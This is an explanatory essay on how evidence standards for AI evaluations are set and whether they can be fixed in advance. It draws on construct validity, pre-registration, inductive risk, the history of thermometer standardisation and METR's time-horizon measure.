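# How evidence standards for AI evaluations are set, and whether they can be fixed in advance

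## What an AI evaluation claims and what it would mean to fix its standard in advance

An AI evaluation is a test or structured examination of an AI system, meant to support or refute a claim about it. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to decide whether to release them, and governments increasingly treat them as a regulatory tool. Each evaluation needs a standard of evidence, a written or unwritten rule for which results are enough to accept the claim. Some researchers think evaluators can and should write this rule down before testing starts, while others think evaluators can only work it out as they test.

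Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 chemistry questions correctly. A tutor concludes that it will get about nine in ten similar questions right. A journalist writes that it reasons like a chemist. A manager at the company that built the model decides that it can safely advise laboratory staff. The tutor's conclusion assumes only that the 100 questions were a fair sample of similar questions and that the model had not seen them in training. Even then, because of chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere between roughly 83% and 94%. The journalist must also assume that a model that answers such questions correctly is reasoning about chemistry. The manager needs to know things the questions didn't test, such as what the model does when a technician leaves out a detail, and how bad its mistakes are.

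In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) set out claims that people draw from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claims range from accuracy on such questions to general reasoning ability. They argue that a claim needs more evidence the wider the gap between what the test measured and what the claim is about. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by some of the same researchers, summarizes this as asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

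### Six things that can be fixed

"Fixing the standard" can mean fixing any of six things, and testers can settle one while leaving the others open. For the chemistry test, a full set might look like this:

| What the testers fix | In the chemistry example |
|---|---|
| The claim | The model answers at least 80% of first-year chemistry questions correctly, without web access |
| The construct (the property they mean to measure) | Knowledge of first-year chemistry, as distinct from skill at multiple-choice tests |
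| The tasks and protocol | Which 100 questions, the wording of the prompt, the tools available, the number of attempts |
| The scoring rule | One mark for the right letter, none for a right answer in the wrong format |
| The pass mark | 88, the lowest score whose 95% interval stays above 80% |
| The inference from result to decision | A pass lets the company offer the model as a study aid, and nothing more |

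Claims about AI evaluations can be much more exact than they usually are. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for claims from trials that measure how AI access changes what people do. The template includes the people and the task, the kind of access, the size of the change with its confidence interval, the comparison group and the study period. It ends with a statement that any broader claim needs more evidence. Claims that don't fit the template usually go beyond the evidence.

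A construct is a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height, the comparison used in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In AI testing, the construct is often a capability, meaning what a system can do under suitable conditions, or a propensity, meaning what it tends to do under given conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a philosophical definition from Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A failed test may therefore mean that the model lacks the capability or that the test did not bring it out. A single score can also reflect both capability and propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely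 to succeed at persuasion tasks, so a low persuasion score does not show whether the skill or the tendency is low. Capabilities and propensities may also need different scales. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) marks each test item with an interval on a scale of tendency from −3 to +3, whereas an ordinary capability test would give it a level of difficulty.

Testers who agree on the construct can still pick tasks that don't measure it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark (a shared set of test tasks with a scoring method) that takes its questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that allows no calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles arithmetic with larger numbers.

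A scoring rule can be flawed even if the rest of the evaluation is sound. The ImageNet challenge, for years the main benchmark in image recognition, counted an answer as correct if the right label was among five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) observe in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a model shown a miniature schnauzer could guess the breed together with "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" and still earn full credit. The pass mark is a separate choice, and Salaudeen and colleagues note that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the pass mark does not suit the use or the consequences of a wrong classification.

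The last step, from result to decision, adds conditions that a score alone cannot meet. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a decision rule has to reflect what is useful, treat subgroups fairly and do no harm to the wider system. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) suggests limiting the decision to what the evidence supports. A firm that cannot afford a full study can audit a modest number of closed cases, run the system in shadow mode alongside its existing process for a while, and log incidents. It then gets a narrower permission, with the untested risks on record, and can widen that permission as evidence comes in.

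### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct that testers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which cannot be measured directly to check a test's results. One check is convergent validity, which requires that scores on several tests of the same construct, such as mathematical reasoning, rise and fall together. Another is discriminant validity, which requires that those scores correlate less closely with scores on tests of unrelated abilities.

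Benchmark makers often skip this work. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, published no later than 2024. Most articles (78.2%) defined the property they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement was moderate (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Still, the coding errors would have to be very large for the true share of articles with evidence of construct validity to be nearly all instead of about half.

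Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a four-level framework adapted from the social sciences to show where a score can diverge from the construct it is meant to measure. Their running example is the amount of model output that demeans social groups.

- The background concept is everything that people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
- The systematised concept is an explicit definition. The testers choose certain groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They list linguistic patterns to count, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease, and they specify that the measure is the sum of the counts.
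- The instrument is the practical apparatus: annotators, written guidelines, a procedure for adding up.
- The measurements are the numbers that come out when the testers apply the instrument to a sample of outputs.

The levels separate objections to the definition from objections to the instrument. Someone with a disability may object that the definition's list leaves out a common pattern, calling disabled people "inspirational", and needs no knowledge of software to do so. An auditor may find a bug that drops one pattern from the total, which is a fault in the instrument. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument, after which nobody can say exactly what the numbers measure. For example, a model's measured rate of regurgitation, or reproducing pieces of its training data, depends on whether a match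 of 30 tokens (words or fragments of words) counts or whether 50 are required.

This matters for fixing standards in advance because an instrument is much easier to fix than a definition. A team can lock its questions and scoring script and still argue afterwards about what the score measured. Wallach and colleagues say that testers often go back and revise the definition because of feasibility and cost, so the levels aren't settled once, from top to bottom.

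### Three strengths of "in advance"

In its weakest sense, "in advance" means before anyone sees the results. The usual method is pre-registration, in which researchers file the hypothesis, main outcome and analysis plan with a third party before they collect data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological danger, has a minimum requirement that developers state what results would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party.

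In a stronger sense, fixing a standard in advance means fixing it before the system exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a real case. (P-hacking is trying out analysis choices until one gives a significant result.) On 25 March 2026 the researchers registered their datasets, 11 model configurations, rules for reading and excluding outputs, and the thresholds for what would count as hacking. They committed to a confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model to appear afterwards, which was Grok 4.20, and treated five later models as exploratory follow-ups. Nobody could have tuned the plan to a model that did not exist, but the researchers had already debugged the protocol by running all 11 configurations on 14 older models as a pilot. How well such a plan applies to the next model depends on how much that model resembles the earlier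 ones.

In the strongest sense, a standard is fixed in advance for every system of a given kind. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, describe this as the normal ambition of AI evaluation, which seeks a generic method that testers can apply at scale to make different systems directly comparable. But a metric chosen for all cases may leave out what matters in one of them. Wallach and colleagues hold that testers must examine validity afresh whenever they take an instrument into a new context. If they are right, testers can use the same procedure for every system without its results meaning the same thing in every context.

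Some of the six things can be fixed more firmly than others. For example, a public question set can stay the same for every model while each developer picks its own pass mark after seeing its model's score.

### Limits from theory, tools and context

Limits from theory come from what people think the property is. Most benchmarks report average accuracy, and Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, show that this already assumes a theory, in which

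observed score = true score + random error,

and every question is equally informative. A rival, item response theory, treats ability as a hidden quantity θ and sets

probability of a correct answer = σ(aθ − b),

where b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. Two models that both score 90 on the chemistry test can come out with different abilities if their errors fall on questions with different values of a.

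Jo and Wilson ran seven open models on eight language and reasoning tasks and analysed the answers under four theories. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions. Two of the theories split ability into separate skills, and their estimates of social reasoning differed markedly because one of them allowed failures to be attributed to missing world knowledge instead. All four theories also treat errors as random, although rewording a question can shift a model's answers systematically. The two single-score theories, however, generally gave the same ranking of the models. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models also kept their order when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set from scratch, although they did about 11% to 14% worse. A standard for "A is better than B" therefore looks easier to fix in advance than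 a standard for "A is good enough".

Tools limit which evaluations people can run and score. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) separates the computing, time and staff needed to develop an evaluation from those needed to run it. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single run of HELM, Stanford's broad suite of tests, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours on A100 chips for the open ones. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop within a few hours. For scoring, specialist annotators cost more than crowdworkers, and the two groups notice different things.

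Context means who will use the result and how an error would affect them. If the chemistry test decides whether students get a study aid, the main worry is a score that is too high. A low score is reassuring when the test is used to decide whether a model knows enough to help a poisoner, so testers have to worry that they did not draw out everything the model can do. Wallach and colleagues say that high-stakes uses call for a higher standard of evidence, but admit that there is no definitive answer to how valid is valid enough. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* likewise still relies on a value judgement wherever the evidence is incomplete.

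### The two views

On one view, evaluators work out standards as they use them. Weidinger and colleagues argue that choosing what to measure, designing the metric and building the instrument depend on one another, so progress on one forces changes in the rest. Philosophers and historians have described this process in the development of thermometers, and Weidinger and colleagues also describe it in car safety. Safety efforts first aimed to reduce drivers' mistakes, then to protect a car's occupants in a crash, and later, in Europe, to protect pedestrians and cyclists as well. If regulators had fixed the first definition of a safe car, they would have kept measuring the wrong thing. Salaudeen and colleagues likewise call validation iterative and say that no single checklist completes it. On this view, people who write a rule before testing don't yet know what the test will teach them, and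 keeping to the rule can mean ignoring what they learn.

The other view starts from developers' incentives. Abdu and Jacobs stress that the companies that build and sell AI systems are also key players in designing and promoting the evaluations. Formal technical standards, by contrast, rest on expert consensus and usually on a recognised body. A developer that can reinterpret its results after seeing them has a strong incentive to find that the model passed, and outsiders cannot tell an honest refinement from a convenient one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* favours pre-registration because of the danger of "goal-post shifting". Developers can still depart from a registered plan, but because there is a dated record, they have to do so openly and give a reason.

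Many people hold parts of both views. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends pre-registering the protocol and also describes evaluation results as provisional and dependent on context. The views conflict mainly when a standard changes after a result is in, because the change may have fixed a flaw in the test or protected a preferred conclusion. To tell which happened, it helps to ask what was fixed in advance, what changed, what forced the change, and who decided.

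Suppose a second model takes the chemistry test and scores 86, two short of the pass mark. A chemist at the company rechecks the 14 wrong answers, finds that the model was right and the answer key wrong on three of them, and corrects the key. The model now has 89 and passes. The questions and the pass mark stayed fixed, but the developer decided to change the key because it contained real errors. Each correction was right, but the procedure was biased because rechecking only the answers marked wrong can only raise the score. Rechecking all 100 might also have turned up wrong answers that were marked right because they matched errors in the key.

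## How thermometers were standardised before there was a standard

The best-known account of how scientists came to trust thermometers is *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang. It starts from a circular problem. Checking a thermometer means comparing its reading with the true temperature, which only a thermometer can give. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman marked degrees by his own standard, with no reference to anyone else's. By the 1850s physicists had a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance. Scientists revised the rules for accepting a thermometer several times along the way, rather than drawing them up at the start.

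### The unsteady boiling point

A thermometer maker needs fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, lists 22 proposed fixed points from about 1600 to 1771. They include snow, melting butter, the heat of blood, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which a person can bear to hold a hand still.

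But checking that a cellar stays at one temperature already takes a thermometer. The first checks used thermoscopes, in which an expanding fluid shows that one thing is hotter than another without giving a number. People trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with touch, and could then use them to correct touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other, while the thermoscope gives a single reading. Under what Chang calls the principle of respect, a new standard has to agree with the old one well enough to be credible, and may then overrule it in places.

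Freezing and boiling water became the usual fixed points, but the temperature of boiling water was far from steady. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s marked with two boiling points, one at about 204°F, where water "begins to boyle", and one at 212°F, where it boils "vehemently". Its maker, George Adams, supplied instruments to the king, so the two marks were not an amateur's mistake.

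In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee under Henry Cavendish to settle the fixed points of thermometers. Air pressure caused part of the variation in water's boiling point, so the committee specified a standard pressure of 29.8 inches of mercury. The rest of the variation was harder to deal with. One member, Jean-André De Luc, had found that dissolved air made water boil at a lower temperature, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air. The water then reached 112.2°C before it exploded. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac later reported that water boiled at 101.2°C in glass and at exactly 100°C in metal. By 1869 Georg Krebs had heated liquid water to an estimated 200°C at ordinary pressure. Chang repeated some of the simpler experiments in London in 2004 and 2007 and found that the boiling temperature varied by about 3°C between vessels.

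All these people measured variation in the boiling point with thermometers whose makers had assumed it was fixed. Chang's companion page, *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* (University of Cambridge), explains why this was less absurd than it sounds. Water reached the extreme temperatures before boiling started, then cooled once it was under way. The air in ordinary water and the slight dirt in ordinary pots also keep water from overheating. The committee told makers to hang the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. In a properly closed vessel, the steam's temperature hardly changed with the depth of the water or the speed of boiling.

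According to the University of Cambridge's pages, Cavendish believed that steam was steadier than boiling water, but De Luc doubted it, and the committee recommended steam without reaching a firm consensus. A century later, John Aitken showed that steam can cool below its supposed condensing point if the air contains no dust. The steam point had seemed fixed only because air is nearly always dusty and nobody had thought to filter it. The committee had written a good rule and told every maker to follow it years before anyone could explain why it worked.

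### Regnault's test of comparability

Two fixed points do not settle the degrees in between. If a maker marks mercury, alcohol and water thermometers at 0 and 100 and divides each scale evenly, the alcohol will read 44 and the water 26 when the mercury reads 50. As NYU's slides explain, scientists cannot observe temperature (X), so they infer it from the height of the liquid (Y), which they can observe. To do this they need a law, X = f(Y), but testing that law would require values of both X and Y, and they have only Y. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law.

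De Luc tried to work out the temperature without relying on a thermometer. He reasoned that a mixture of equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points must be exactly halfway between them. At a calculated 40 degrees on his 80-degree scale, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he concluded that mercury was the best choice. His reasoning works only if water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature. René-Just Haüy's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were cooler than De Luc had calculated, while John Dalton's implied that they were hotter. Both men took heat to be a fluid called caloric, an idea that physicists later abandoned. De Luc's experiment was careful, but it could not settle which liquid was best while the theory behind it was in dispute.

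Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimenter who published his results in 1847, required only comparability, meaning that all thermometers of the same type must agree with one another if that type is accurate. Anyone can check this without knowing the true temperature or holding any theory of heat. Because glass also expands when heated, Regnault compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass. The table compares their readings, in degrees Celsius, with those of an air thermometer, which works by the pressure of enclosed air.

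| Air thermometer | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury in crystal | 100.00 | 150.40 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 360.50 |
| Mercury in ordinary glass | 100.00 | 149.80 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 354.00 |
| Mercury in green glass | 100.00 | 150.30 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – |
| Mercury in Swedish glass | 100.00 | 150.15 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – |

Two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees at the top of the range, and nothing about either one showed which was right. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, giving pressures of 763 mm and 583 mm of mercury at 0°C. Their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees up to about 340°C. He announced that he would use only air thermometers above 100°C.

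Regnault needed the temperature of the air in the thin tubes of his air thermometer, and he measured it with mercury thermometers, the type he had just discredited. Chang defends this by arguing that the tubes held little air and stayed in a range where mercury is reliable. In any case, the test compared the final readings, which agreed.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a thermometer is right, since air thermometers could all be wrong together. The test also assumes that a body has only one temperature at a time, which Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can prove. The test might have produced no winner if two types had each been consistent but disagreed with each other, or if every type had failed. How strict the test is depends on what the experimenter varies. Someone who made mercury thermometers only in ordinary glass might have found that they agreed fairly well. When Regnault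 replaced air with a sulphur gas, the reading moved by almost 3 degrees near 320°C, so "gas thermometers" would have been too broad a type to pass. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, points out that there is always something else to vary, and that at some point a trained person has to judge that the agreement is good enough.

Regnault could have written down his rule of comparability before he took any readings, though he couldn't have said which instrument would pass. The rule also doesn't specify how many tenths of a degree count as agreement.

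### Thomson's definition

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on how mercury, air or any other substance expands. In 1848 he based one on the Carnot engine, an imaginary frictionless engine that produces work as heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. He defined the degree so that a unit of heat passing down through one degree would produce the same amount of work anywhere on the scale. Nobody can build a Carnot engine, so Thomson had to work out the scale from measurements on steam. According to NYU's slides, a body at 200°C by the air thermometer came out at about 180 on his scale.

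Thomson then changed the definition. Sadi Carnot had assumed that heat passes through an engine undiminished, like water over a mill wheel, but James Joule's experiments convinced Thomson that some of the heat turns into work. His definition of 1854 was

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂,

where Q₁ is the heat that a Carnot engine takes in at temperature T₁ and Q₂ is the heat that it gives out at temperature T₂. If an engine takes in 400 units and gives out 300, the two temperatures stand in the ratio 4 to 3. On this scale, the air thermometer was off by no more than about 0.41 degrees up to 300°C. That was partly by design, because Thomson had picked a form of the definition that he knew would stay close to the air thermometer.

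So he adjusted the theory to suit the instrument, and next he and Joule adjusted the instrument to suit the theory. They forced gases through a narrow opening and measured how much they cooled. An ideal gas would not cool at all, so the cooling showed how far a real gas thermometer departs from the theoretical scale. A later method, which the slides credit to Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier, writes the law for a real gas as

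pv = (1 − φ)RT,

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant and φ is a small correction that itself depends on T. To find T one needs φ, and to find φ one needs T. The way out is to put the uncorrected air reading in for T, calculate φ, correct the reading, and repeat. This works because φ is only about a tenth of one per cent at the freezing point, so a small error in T barely changes it.

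### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this whole pattern epistemic iteration. People build each stage of knowledge on the one before to better serve some aim of inquiry, such as precision or scope. They start from a system they know to be imperfect, because they have no other, and use it to find its own faults. Chang compares this to looking through his scratched glasses and seeing the scratches. NYU's slides distinguish enrichment, which refines the starting system, from self-correction, which changes its claims.

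The slides also describe a circular problem that Daniel Fahrenheit faced, in which repeated attempts can get closer to the answer. He wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel warmed or cooled the mixture. To avoid this, the vessel had to start at the mixture's temperature, which was what he was trying to find. Suppose that temperature is 40 degrees, and the vessel absorbs a quarter as much heat per degree as the liquid. If the vessel starts at 50, the mixture measures 42. If a fresh vessel is warmed to 42, the mixture measures 40.4, and a third attempt, with the vessel at 40.4, gives 40.08.

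In that example the right answer existed all along. Chang makes a bolder claim about absolute temperature, that its values did not exist until someone had successfully connected the abstract concept to physical operations. A realist would reply that objects had absolute temperatures before Thomson was born. One can accept Chang's history without accepting this claim. A realist would say that nobody could have fixed the standard in 1700 because people did not know enough, whereas on Chang's view there was nothing definite yet for the standard to be about.

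Chang also judges progress by qualities such as simplicity, precision and scope, since nobody can check directly whether a measure has come closer to the truth. This approach seems reasonable for Regnault, who had nothing to sell, but it gives less protection against a tester who picks the quality on which a favourite instrument does well.

### Ideas, things and marks

Ian Hacking found the same back-and-forth in laboratories generally. His "The Self-Vindication of the Laboratory Sciences" (1992) divides the elements of an experiment into ideas (the questions, the theories and the experimenter's understanding of how the apparatus works), things (the sample, the detectors and the tools) and marks (the data and everything people do to process and interpret them). The physicist Pierre Duhem had already observed that scientists can save a theory from a result that contradicts it by giving up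 a background assumption instead. Hacking added that they can also rebuild the detector or reprocess the data. Over the years, the ideas, things and marks come to fit one another. Scientists then test a theory on apparatus they consider sound partly because its results fit the theory, which Hacking called self-vindication. He proposed this to explain why mature laboratory sciences are so stable. He did not think it made them arbitrary, because getting everything to fit is hard.

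Andrew Pickering, in *The Mangle of Practice* (1995), describes the process as it happens. Scientists pursue a goal, meet an obstacle in the world (resistance), and change their equipment, theory or goal in response (accommodation). One of his cases is the Italian physicist Giacomo Morpurgo's search for free quarks, particles that should carry a third or two-thirds of an electron's charge. Morpurgo's first apparatus gave charges of any size, which made no sense on any theory. He tinkered with it and found that when he moved two metal plates further apart, the charges came out as whole multiples of the electron's charge. He worked out why the earlier arrangement had given misleading results, and then reported that he had found no fractional charges.

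A pre-registered plan would have forced Morpurgo to disclose that change, though it could hardly have specified in advance where to put the plates. It is awkward that he stopped adjusting when the results looked sensible. In *How Experiments End* (1987), Peter Galison argues that constraints from theory, from equipment and from what colleagues will accept narrow down both what experimenters try and when they stop looking for errors. These constraints can save them from chasing every stray effect, but can also mislead them. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of iron for which their theory predicted a value of 1. They reported 1.02, but later experimenters found a value near 2.

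### The experimenters' regress

If scientists adjust theory, apparatus and data until they agree, the agreement may prove very little. The sociologist Harry Collins made this objection in *Changing Order* (1985), drawing mainly on the search for gravitational waves. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with large aluminium bars, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. Physicists could not tell which detectors worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, which they needed a working detector to find out. Collins called this problem the experimenters' regress and argued that experiment alone cannot resolve it. On his account, physicists settled the dispute by judging one another's competence and credibility. The same problem arises when an AI model fails a test of hacking skill and one group concludes that the model is weak while another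 concludes that the test is flawed.

Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, replied that there had been independent checks. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors, and their method of analysis picked these up better than Weber's did. Weber had also reported that his detector and one at another laboratory had registered signals at the same moments, but he had mixed up the time zones, and the recordings were about four hours apart. Collins answered that an artificial pulse is a fair test only if real waves resemble it. That is true, and it limits what calibration can prove, but it doesn't apply to the time-zone error, which can be recognised without a theory of gravity.

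A different reply relies on agreement between different kinds of instrument. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking describes small dense bodies in blood platelets that show up under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two microscopes work by different physics, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false image. In 1837 Claude Pouillet wanted to measure the freezing point of mercury, which a mercury thermometer cannot do. He first checked a thermocouple, which works by the electric current across a junction of two metals, against an air thermometer. The thermocouple gave a freezing point of −40.5°C, and according to NYU's slides, six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. Pouillet had no foundation for any of the three methods, but it is hard to see why air, alcohol and an electric current should all be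 wrong by the same amount.

This kind of agreement is stronger evidence when the instruments differ more. If one team writes two sets of chemistry questions from the same textbook, their results may agree because both sets share the textbook's gaps.

Thalos, a philosopher at the University of Tennessee, argues that certifying that a quantity is measurable on a given scale in an important sense comes before theorising about it. Regnault's work fits this well, because he showed that the air thermometer gave one consistent number without committing himself to any theory of what heat is.

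### How the cost of error sets the pass mark

Richard Rudner argued in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953) that how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Independent checks and agreement do not determine the amount. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so whoever accepts one has decided that the remaining chance of error is tolerable. In Rudner's example, people should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

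The 100-question chemistry test can show how this works. Suppose there are only two kinds of model, equally common: good ones, which get 90% of such questions right, and poor ones, which get 80%. The company should accept a model when

odds that it is good > cost of accepting a poor model ÷ cost of rejecting a good one.

The odds start at 1. Each right answer multiplies them by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. After k right answers,

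odds = 1.125ᵏ × 0.5¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ.

The company might consider accepting a poor model as bad as rejecting a good one if the model is a study aid, but 100 times worse if it advises laboratory staff.

| Use | Ratio of costs | Pass mark | Poor models that pass | Good models that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study aid | 1 | 86 | 8% | 7% |
| Advice to laboratory staff | 100 | 92 | 0.1% | 68% |

A model that scores 90 passes for one use and fails for the other on the same evidence. The stricter pass mark also rejects two-thirds of the good models. The company could make both kinds of mistake rarer by asking more questions, but to set the pass mark it would still need to know how bad one mistake is relative to the other.

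The earlier pass mark of 88 came from a 95% confidence interval, with no mention of how bad each kind of error would be. But under the assumptions here, 88 is the right mark only if accepting a poor model is between about 3.4 and 7.7 times as bad as rejecting a good one.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do with it. Rudner had already answered that anyone who reports a probability has accepted that the probability is correct. Jeffrey's advice is still reasonable for a simple score, where the tester can publish the 90 and let each buyer choose a pass mark. It works less well for choices that come before the score. "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (Heather Douglas, 2000) discusses studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists who examined the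 same liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Calling the borderline slides tumours rather than healthy leads to more false alarms but fewer missed cancers. Whoever grades the chemistry test must likewise decide how to mark a half-right answer, and a buyer who sees only the total cannot undo that decision.

Inductive risk is therefore a reason not to set a single pass mark for every use of a model. It is also a good reason for testers to write down the intended use, and how serious each kind of mistake would be, before they see any scores, because afterwards they can easily convince themselves that the mistake they are about to risk is not very serious.

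### Carrying the account over to AI

In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) also draws on the history of measurement, but he wants a more formal result than Weidinger and colleagues do. He calls current AI evaluation a wild west of practices that nobody can compare, and proposes a theory that would specify what testers can observe, what kind of scale each measure uses, and when a comparison between systems is meaningful. He accepts that researchers will not always know the right units beforehand. The history of thermometry suggests that they may have to wait. Thomson's definition came about two and a half centuries after the first fixed points, and he needed readings from existing thermometers to work it out. AI systems also change with training and context in ways that heat does not.

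AI evaluation can adopt Regnault's test sooner, because it needs no theory. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test by following the original recipe, which was a little like comparing thermometers made of the same kind of glass. A more severe test would change the glass, which here means changing the tasks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) cites research on the "benchmark lottery", which argues that small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially reorder the methods being compared. If so, a ranking holds for a particular set of tasks, and a standard that relies on the ranking has to name that set.

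Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is mainly concerned with how far AI performance has run ahead of theory. He distinguishes conceptual rigour (clear terms), epistemic rigour (scientific understanding) and operational rigour (systems that perform reliably in practice). Aircraft engineers also test their designs, but within limits they already understand. In AI, he argues, operational rigour "substitutes for" prior understanding. Developers try things, keep what scores well, and explain it later if they can.

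The lack of an agreed explanation does not by itself make AI evaluation hopeless. The Royal Society's committee recommended steam for setting the boiling point on thermometers without one, and the recommendation worked. But it covered one narrow procedure, under conditions that makers could reproduce, whereas people often treat a benchmark score as evidence of ability well beyond the tasks in the benchmark. Developers also use benchmarks as targets for improvement, so measuring changes what they build next. Scaling laws, which relate a model's training error to its size, data and computing power, let developers estimate the final error before they pay for a large training run, but they have no comparable rule for when a good score will hold up on unfamiliar inputs.

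## METR's time horizon and the choices behind one number

METR, a non-profit research group, tests how well AI models complete long software tasks on their own. It reports the result as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's chart shows these horizons growing exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law and that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and still uses the same formula, but it has changed the tasks and how it fits the formula to the results.

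### From timed tasks to a horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) built the first version of the time horizon from 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. Longer tasks include writing a program that converts data from one format to another, which takes about an hour, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours.

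METR turned these tasks into a score for each model in four steps.

1. Skilled professionals attempted the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours make a two-hour task. For 21 tasks without usable times, researchers estimated the length.
2. Each model attempted each task about eight times.
3. A program scored each attempt, and METR counted it as a pass or a failure. If a task gave a score on a scale, METR set the pass mark at roughly what a person achieved.
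4. METR fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's results, with success falling as human time rose, and read off the length at which the curve crossed 50%.

The curve is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory. METR chooses h and β separately for each model to fit its passes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Item response theory would estimate the difficulty of a task from the models' answers, but METR takes it from the clock. The logarithm means that going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

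On this measure, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Horizons doubled about every seven months. METR fixed some of the test before seeing results. Its staff wrote the 66 shortest tasks without running any models on them, and developed the models' prompts on separate tasks.

### How much the reliability bar matters

On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50%. METR put its horizon at 80% success at 27 minutes. Those two figures are enough to work out the slope, and with it the length at any other success rate:

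length = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon of 289 minutes and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Getting from 289 minutes to 27 takes about 3.4 halvings, so each halving multiplies the odds by about 1.5. The log-odds of success therefore fall by about 0.4 per doubling of task length, or about 0.58 per unit of the natural logarithm of task length.

| Success rate | Odds | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
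|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 7 seconds |

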